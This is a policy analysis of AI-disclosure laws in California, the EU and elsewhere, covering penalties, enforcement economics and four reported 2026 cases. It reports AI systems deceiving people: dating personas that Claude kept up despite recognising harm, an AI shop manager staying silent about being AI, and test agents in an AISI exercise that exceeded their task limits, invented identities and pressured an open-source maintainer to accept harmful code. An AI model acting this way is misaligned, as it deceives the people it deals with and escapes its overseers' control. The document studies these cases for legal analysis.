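The table compares the penalties in the main disclosure laws. Colorado's entry describes the state's AI Act as passed in 2024, which Perkins Coie also covers. The entry for California's companion chatbot law comes from Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*.

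| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can the deceived person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001, through the UCL | Public prosecutors | $2,500 per violation | Only under the UCL, after losing money or property |
| California AB 410 (not enacted) | Public prosecutors | $1,000 per violation | No |
| California SB 243 | Injured people | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Yes, if injured |
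| Utah | Consumer protection division | $2,500 per violation | No |
| Maine, through its Unfair Trade Practices Act | Attorney General | $10,000 per intentional violation | Some consumers who lose money or property |
| Colorado | Attorney General | $20,000 per violation | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | National authorities and the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Can complain to an authority |

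SB 243 has the most useful private remedy because its fixed $1,000 means an injured person doesn't have to prove the size of a small loss. A legislature could give hired helpers the same right. However, fixed damages attract lawsuits over trivial omissions, and a business that forgot one line in an email template could face thousands of claims.

Federal action could weaken the state laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that 36 attorneys general opposed a proposal in Congress to override state laws on AI risks in November 2025. Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 1001 stays in force unless Congress overrides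 it or a court strikes it down. If Congress did override state AI laws, general laws such as the UCL would be more likely to survive than statutes written specifically for bots.

### Enforcement in the EU

The main enforcers of Article 50 are the market surveillance authorities in each EU member state, which check that products on sale comply with EU law. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is responsible if the same company provides both the agent and the model it runs on. The office also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. If a small software firm built Dana on another company's model, the Lisbon courier's case would go to a Portuguese authority.

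The courier does not need to have lost money to complain. According to the European Commission's guidelines, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, and an authority can also start a case on its own. A trade union or a courier app could therefore complain using reports from many couriers, none of whom could prove much alone.

EU authorities can also establish a breach without some of the hardest steps, such as finding someone who was deceived or proving intent. Article 50(1) covers how a provider designs its agent, so an authority can get a copy and test whether it discloses that it is an AI. EU product law lets authorities buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. Intent or negligence can still affect the size of the fine. Testing works well for agents on sale, but not for one that a fraudster has built at home.

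For large companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and one with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000, both 3 percent of turnover. But the small firm may have much less to lose if it can close and reopen under another name.

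Authorities have little guidance for judging whether AI agents meet the disclosure duty. The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content covers marking and labelling, but not the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI, so providers choose their own ways of doing so. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The duty has applied only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge enforcement by the number of fines.

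### When hiding the AI pays

A company that cares only about money will hide its AI if doing so earns more than the expected fine. If hiding the AI earns *g* dollars per message, the fine is *F*, and the chance of paying it is *p*, hiding is profitable when *p* is less than *g*/*F*. For example, if hiding earns $5 a message because couriers charge people less than they charge machines, and the fine is $2,500, hiding is profitable when fewer than 1 in 500 hidden messages lead to a fine.

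That sounds easy for an enforcer to beat, but every step in a case has to succeed. These figures are illustrative.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The courier notices and complains | 10% |
| The prosecutor proves an AI was speaking | 50% |
| The prosecutor finds the company | 30% |
| The prosecutor proves intent | 20% |
| The state collects the fine | 50% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.15 percent chance of a fine. With a $2,500 fine, the expected fine is $3.75 per message, so hiding the AI is still profitable. Without the intent requirement, the chance would rise to 0.75 percent and the expected fine to $18.75. Even AB 410's lower penalty of $1,000 would then produce an expected fine of $7.50, enough to make hiding the AI unprofitable. With these numbers, dropping the intent requirement would deter hiding the AI more than keeping the fine at $2,500 instead of $1,000.

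The calculation assumes that prosecutors take every complaint. If they took one in ten, AB 410's expected fine would fall to 75 cents. The $2,500 is also a maximum, and a court could impose a much smaller fine.

The number of messages matters too, because one complaint can expose a whole operation. Suppose each undisclosed AI message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a successful case, and the court then fines the company $2,500 for every such message it sent. If a company sends 1,000 messages, the chance of at least one successful case is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 percent, and the total fine would be $2.5 million. Its expected fine is therefore about $238,000, compared with the $5,000 it earns from hiding the AI. For a company that sends only one message, the expected fine is 25 cents.

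Fines per violation can deter a business that contacts thousands of couriers, even if enforcement is weak. They do little to deter an agent that needs only one person to do one thing, which may be the more dangerous case.

### Senders that fines do not reach

If an operator is anonymous or in a country that will not cooperate, the chance of collecting a fine is close to zero, so raising the fine to $1 million would barely increase deterrence. The EU's rules apply to foreign providers, but an authority may have nothing to seize if the company has no office or money in the EU. Blocking the agent's accounts or stopping payments to it may work better, because authorities can reach platforms and banks more easily.

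Fines may not deter a misaligned AI. If it runs on servers that nobody admits to controlling, there is no owner to fine. Otherwise, the owner pays, and the AI has no reason to care unless losing the money interferes with its goal. For example, an AI that needs a courier today may gain from hiding that it is an AI, even if its owner is certain to pay $2,500 next year.

Fining operators can still give them a reason to supervise their agents, but only if the law, like AB 410, does not depend on intent and better supervision would have prevented the lie. Operators have less reason to take precautions if they expect the same fine either way, so courts should be able to reduce the penalty for those that took every reasonable precaution.

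Detecting an undisclosed AI can be useful even when a fine would not help. If the AI is misaligned, how quickly someone stops it matters much more than the size of the penalty. A report from one courier could lead a platform to close Dana's account, or an operator to shut the agent down, before it hires anyone else.

### Whether weakly enforced rules still work

Defenders of disclosure laws can reasonably say that most companies obey laws without first being fined. Large companies have lawyers who read new statutes, and a lawsuit could damage a company's reputation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) says the industry standard is for language models and customer service bots to disclose that they are artificial. Microsoft supported the bill.

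That compliance can be superficial, however. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) cites WIRED magazine's test of chatbots that Meta had modelled on celebrities. Meta labelled the chats as AI-generated, but when WIRED asked a character based on the chef Roy Choi whether it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" Someone who missed the label and asked directly would have got a false answer. It is also hard to attribute the labels to SB 1001, since companies may use them to keep customers' trust.

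Platforms can act against far more accounts than prosecutors can. The Assembly committee reports that Meta took action against 1.4 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2024. But it also cites a study in which researchers easily created AI-run accounts on social media platforms. Most of the platforms had policies against bots, yet they did not detect or remove the accounts. If a courier app's terms banned undisclosed agents, the company could close Dana's account without proving intent in court, but it would first have to find the account.

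ABTL argues that plaintiffs can also base a UCL claim on SB 1001, which gives them an independent standard of wrongful conduct. Private plaintiffs already try to apply older laws to AI. Skadden's *Recent Developments That Could Impact How Companies Offer AI-Based Customer Service Chatbots* (2024) describes a proposed class action that accused Home Depot and Google of wiretapping customers' calls with an AI tool. It also describes a Canadian tribunal's decision that Air Canada had to honour incorrect information from its chatbot, which suggests that a company cannot always avoid responsibility by blaming its software.

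If a courier unknowingly delivered stolen phones, a missing AI disclosure would support the courier's claim not to have known who was behind the job, and might help in a lawsuit against the company. SB 1001 would be a weak basis for either argument if the company did not intend to deceive. A disclosure duty that applied regardless of intent would give the courier a much clearer breach to cite, even if no prosecutor ever enforced it.

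## Working recorded cases through the rules

Dana and her couriers are invented, but in 2026 real people received messages from undisclosed AI systems on dating apps, in a rent dispute, in a job search and on a software project. Not all of them took instructions from the AI. How much a disclosure law could have helped them depended on where they were, when it happened and who was hiding the AI.

### A dating network that told its bots to hide

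Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. About three in four profiles were AI personas running on Anthropic's Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, in roughly 2.36 million messages. Users bought coins to keep chatting.

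The studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. It hired real people to make the calls. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* describes two users. Max Aurel, a logistics worker in Chicago, got a video call from a woman within a minute of joining. It cut off after two minutes, and the app then asked him to buy credits. A man in Texas, who asked CNA to call him Aurelio Calix, sent every match the same message, suggesting a date or a video call if they were real. All of them wanted to stay on the app, so he cancelled his subscription. CNA could not verify which of the men's contacts were people.

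It is less clear what the hired workers knew. The studio recruited them by invitation and paid them for each message, video call and social media follow. When they chatted, a small AI model from another company suggested three replies and they tapped one, so they presumably realised that software was writing their lines. Anthropic does not report whether they knew that most of the other profiles were AI. They may not have known that Claude could apparently answer the same users if they didn't reply. Some may have thought they were just helping a new app seem lively. They would not have learned from a label on the suggested replies that the studio was using their faces to make thousands of bots more convincing.

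SB 1001 fits this case unusually well for users in California. The apps were open to the public, the studio was selling coins, and its instruction never to disclose is close to written proof of intent. The personas also gave false identities, which should satisfy the requirement of deception about content. The studio therefore had to notify these users, and SB 243, the law on companion chatbots, probably required a notice too. Neither law protected Aurel in Illinois or Calix in Texas, but the Federal Trade Commission can act in any state, and its Ashley Madison case also involved fake profiles.

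SB 1001 is harder to apply to the workers' accounts. A person tapped every message, so a court might not call the account a bot even if an AI had written every word. Under the EU's rules, it would be unclear whether choosing one of three suggestions counts as proper human review.

A notice would very probably have changed what users did. Both men told CNA that they wanted a real person, and Aurel said he would not have used the app for an AI. The studio was never likely to give a notice for the same reason. It was also hard to reach, since it bought access to Claude through resellers, and CNA found that two of the apps' Google Play listings led to a company with a virtual-office address in South Dakota.

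Anthropic interrupted the operation by banning the accounts and sharing what it knew with Apple, Google and other AI companies. No disclosure law required Anthropic to look for the studio. A ban is also a limited remedy, because a studio that already uses several companies' models can try to replace the one it has lost.

Claude did not protect users either. It stayed in character in effectively all the conversations Anthropic sampled, despite the rule against this in its constitution. In a few cases it recognised the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who were seriously ill or in distress, but carried on. Anthropic says the studio's prompt looked like ordinary role-play and the deception was not visible from inside any one conversation. This explanation is only partly convincing, because an order never to admit being automated is itself a warning sign.

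### An eviction after an email without a label

Laura Mack, a tenant at Colony Townhome Apartments in Raleigh, North Carolina, owed $3,934.17 in rent. On 8 November 2026 she received an email asking when she could pay. She suggested 30 November. According to Sukheja's *Woman evicted from North Carolina home after apartment's AI assistant approves rent*, the reply was "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works". She received an eviction notice on 16 November and lost her home three days later.

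Mack says the leasing office told her that its AI assistant, Olivia, had written both emails and granted the extension by mistake. Jennings's *Raleigh Tenant Gets An Email Saying She Has Until The 30th* reports that the landlord's representative neither confirmed nor denied that an AI had sent the emails. The analysis below assumes that the office told Mack the truth.

The landlord had not tried to hide Olivia. *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it told residents about the assistant in December 2025 and that Olivia's emails normally carry an AI label. The emails to Mack had no label and ended "Best regards, Colony Townhome Apartments". They mentioned the hole in her bathroom ceiling, which convinced her that someone in the office had written them. The usual labels could have made the mistake more likely by giving tenants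 a reason to assume that a person wrote any email without one, but Mack spoke only about the personal details.

No bot disclosure law required the landlord to tell Mack that she was dealing with an AI. State Senator Jim Burgin has spent three years trying to pass what he calls a "Bot Bill". He filed one version in March 2025 (UNC School of Government, *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)*, 2025), and it was still in committee a year later (*Paging Dr. Chatbot*, 2026). A newer version, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026), went to the Senate's rules committee on 4 May and has not advanced.

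Senate Bill 963 would require companies to identify their chatbots as artificial whenever this is not obvious. It covers companies with more than $100,000 in annual revenue or more than 5,000 monthly users in the United States. Each new interaction would begin with a short notice, and the user would have to agree to continue, for example by clicking "I understand".

This procedure suits a chat window much better than email, because people can read an email before agreeing to anything. The required notice must also say that the chatbot cannot experience love or lust, which would be out of place in a rent reminder. It is also unclear whether the landlord or the firm that supplied Olivia would be providing the chatbot, so if the bill passed in its current form, the two could still dispute who was responsible for the missing label.

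The emails would have fared differently under other laws:

- California's SB 1001 would probably not have helped Mack, since a landlord that normally labels its AI's emails does not seem to intend to deceive anyone.
- AB 410, the California bill that failed in 2025, would have made the landlord responsible for the missing label regardless of intent.
- Maine's law probably would have covered her as a consumer whom the emails could mislead.
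- Under the EU AI Act, an announcement eleven months earlier would not have been enough, and the firm that built Olivia would have had to explain why its label sometimes disappeared.

North Carolina also has general laws against deceiving consumers. *Sending a Message* (2026) describes how the state's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, has used existing law against exploitative housing practices. He has also warned companies not to use AI to break the law and hurt customers. He could try to apply existing law to a misleading email from a landlord's AI, though a single mistaken promise is a weaker case than a deliberate practice.

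A label probably would not have kept Mack in her home. A court had ruled for the landlord on 23 October. The City of Raleigh's *Evictions and Foreclosures* explains that such a ruling becomes final unless one side appeals within 10 calendar days, so Mack had until about 2 November. The emails came six days after that, so they cannot have caused her to miss the deadline.

Mack told reporters that she had kept her home after earlier judgments by paying what she owed. If she had known a machine had agreed to the date, she might have phoned the office, learned the eviction was going ahead, and had another week to find the money or somewhere to live. She might not have found either. UKNIP's *Tenant says AI chatbot approved late rent before eviction* reports that she had told the landlord she was recovering from surgery and couldn't pay on time.

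Mack's main complaint was that the landlord did not keep its word. Burgin made a related point when he told a local television station that notification and liability are separate issues. An AI label might even have weakened her position, because the landlord could have argued that she should not have relied on a machine's promise. A rule like the one a Canadian tribunal applied when it made Air Canada honour its chatbot's mistake would have helped her more, although the court order would still have been an obstacle.

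### A shop manager that recruited its own staff

Andon Labs, a startup that studies what happens when AI agents run businesses, set up a San Francisco shop called Andon Market and made an AI agent, Luna, its manager. NBC News reports that people at the company planned and launched the business, but Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed. Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

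Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked directly. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes this as Luna's choice, and reports that Andon Labs flagged it as behaviour to catch and guard against. The applicants were therefore in much the same position as the TaskRabbit worker, except that Luna seems to have answered truthfully when asked.

Felix Johnson, one of the two people hired, had been wary because of AI scams in recruitment. According to Moneywise, he told reporters that after the interview he was "quite impressed, a little jarred and very surprised" that an AI had hired him, but he still took the job.

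SB 1001 was in force in San Francisco but probably did not require Luna to disclose that it was an AI. The job site Indeed is open to the public, and Luna acted with little human involvement. But a paid job is hardly a sale, and nobody seems to have meant to deceive the applicants, since Andon Labs considered Luna's silence a fault. Even so, AB 410 would have made Andon Labs responsible for that silence.

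Andon Labs then opened a café in Stockholm, which Willison (2026) described in early May in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. According to Fortune, the café's AI manager advertised for a barista, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made job offers. Article 50 did not apply until August, so it gave those applicants no right to know that the interviewer was an AI. An AI that interviewed applicants by phone in Stockholm today would have to identify itself by the start of the call. If Andon Labs built the agent, the company would be responsible for meeting that requirement.

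A notice in the advertisement would probably not have changed the outcome for Johnson, who accepted the job after learning about Luna. But he might never have applied if the word "AI" had made him suspect a scam. Naming a real company that would pay his wages would have reassured him more, which is a practical reason for the European Commission's view that agents should name their principal. Other applicants might have preferred not to have a machine judge them, and a notice would have let them decide whether to apply. Nobody has reported how many other applicants there were or how they felt about it.

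Disclosure also has little effect on how well an AI manages people once they have started work. When Luna later dismissed a worker, the staff knew their manager was an AI, but they still needed a person to check its decisions. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, and someone had to tell it to look the policy up, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

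### A test agent that used false identities

In late July 2026, AI agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to deceive people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

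In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but believes some of the attempts came close to succeeding.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so that the agent thought it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. Nobody told the agent to deceive people or forbade it from doing so, and AISI is unsure when the agent understood that the people were real. The 10 runs out of 122 therefore don't show how often commercial agents would behave this way. The details come from AISI's own investigation. AISI plans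 an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but declined to give interviews to Scientific American.

This is still the closest of the four cases to a misaligned AI looking for an unwitting helper. The agent needed someone with authority to approve something, as an AI posing as a finance director would. The comparison is imperfect because AISI chose the agent's goal, and the agent chose only the means.

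Disclosure laws gave the maintainer almost no protection. The agent acted between 25 and 28 July, a few days before Article 50 began to apply, and the UK has no equivalent. SB 1001 does not cover an unpaid code review or a deception that no person intended. If the same thing had happened to a maintainer in the EU in August, AISI could have argued that it built the agent only for research and never intended it to interact with people. The maintainer's best reply would have been the Commission's broader reading, which covers agents capable of interacting with people.

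GitHub's terms of service did apply, and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken them. It worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It could do this without proving anyone's intent.

A label would not have changed the outcome, because the maintainer refused the code without one. Checking the request, rather than knowing who sent it, protected the project. AISI also gives some credit to people's caution about AI-generated code, so a suspicion that software was involved may have helped. But the code was just as dangerous whoever wrote it, and a careful review could have caught it from a human too. Maintainers have the advantage of routinely reviewing strangers' work, whereas Mack had no similar habit of checking emails from her landlord.

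### Ways around a disclosure law

A sender can avoid a bot law by putting a human between the AI and the recipient, as the dating studio did with its paid workers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that also combined the two, using human operators and an automated chatbot to target young men in Indonesia. General laws against deceptive business practices still help, because they depend on the impression a business gives its customers, whoever sends the message. They help less when a foreman passes on an AI's orders by word of mouth, since the labourers are not customers. The labourers would have to rely on employment law and on the foreman's responsibility for what he tells them to do.

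If the operator instructs the AI to hide that it is an AI, a prosecutor can use those instructions to prove intent, but has to obtain them first. In the dating case, Anthropic had access to the instructions, so it enforced its usage policy faster than anyone could have enforced a statute.

From 1 January 2027, a New York law will bar companies from offering minors AI companions that present themselves as human or as an authority figure, or that claim a professional relationship with the minor, according to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). The law comes closer than the others to dealing with an AI that poses as someone's boss, but it protects only minors and excludes certain customer service and internal business uses.

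When nobody can find the provider, the useful rules are those that apply to companies that can be found, such as app stores, payment firms, platforms and model developers. Apple and Google can remove apps that break their store rules, and a model developer can close accounts. These decisions are mostly voluntary, and their effect depends on how well the company can recognise the same operator under a new name.

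An AI can also conceal that it is an AI without being told to. A disclosure duty that does not depend on intent would work well for an agent like Luna, whose owner is known and willing to fix the problem. It would have given Andon Labs a reason to check what Luna told applicants before any jobs were advertised. It would also suit a label that fails by accident, as Olivia's apparently did. It would have done much less about AISI's test agent, which invented identities without its operators' knowledge. In that case, the platform's rules on fake accounts and the maintainer's own review were the only protections that did not depend on the agent or its operators.

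The table gives the position in each case. For the dating network, it assumes that the user was in California.

| Case | Who was misled | Disclosure law in force | Who owed a notice | Was it given? | Would it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating apps, April 2026 | Users, and perhaps the paid workers | SB 1001, and probably SB 243 | The studio | No, the studio forbade it | Very probably for users, unclear for workers |
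| Raleigh eviction, November 2026 | A tenant | None | Nobody | No, the usual label was missing | Probably not, but she might have had more time to prepare |
| Andon Market, 2026 | Job applicants | SB 1001, which probably did not cover hiring | Probably nobody | Only to those who asked | Probably not for Johnson, unknown for others |
| AISI test, July 2026 | An open-source maintainer | None that clearly applied | Probably nobody | No, the agent used false identities | No, the maintainer refused anyway |
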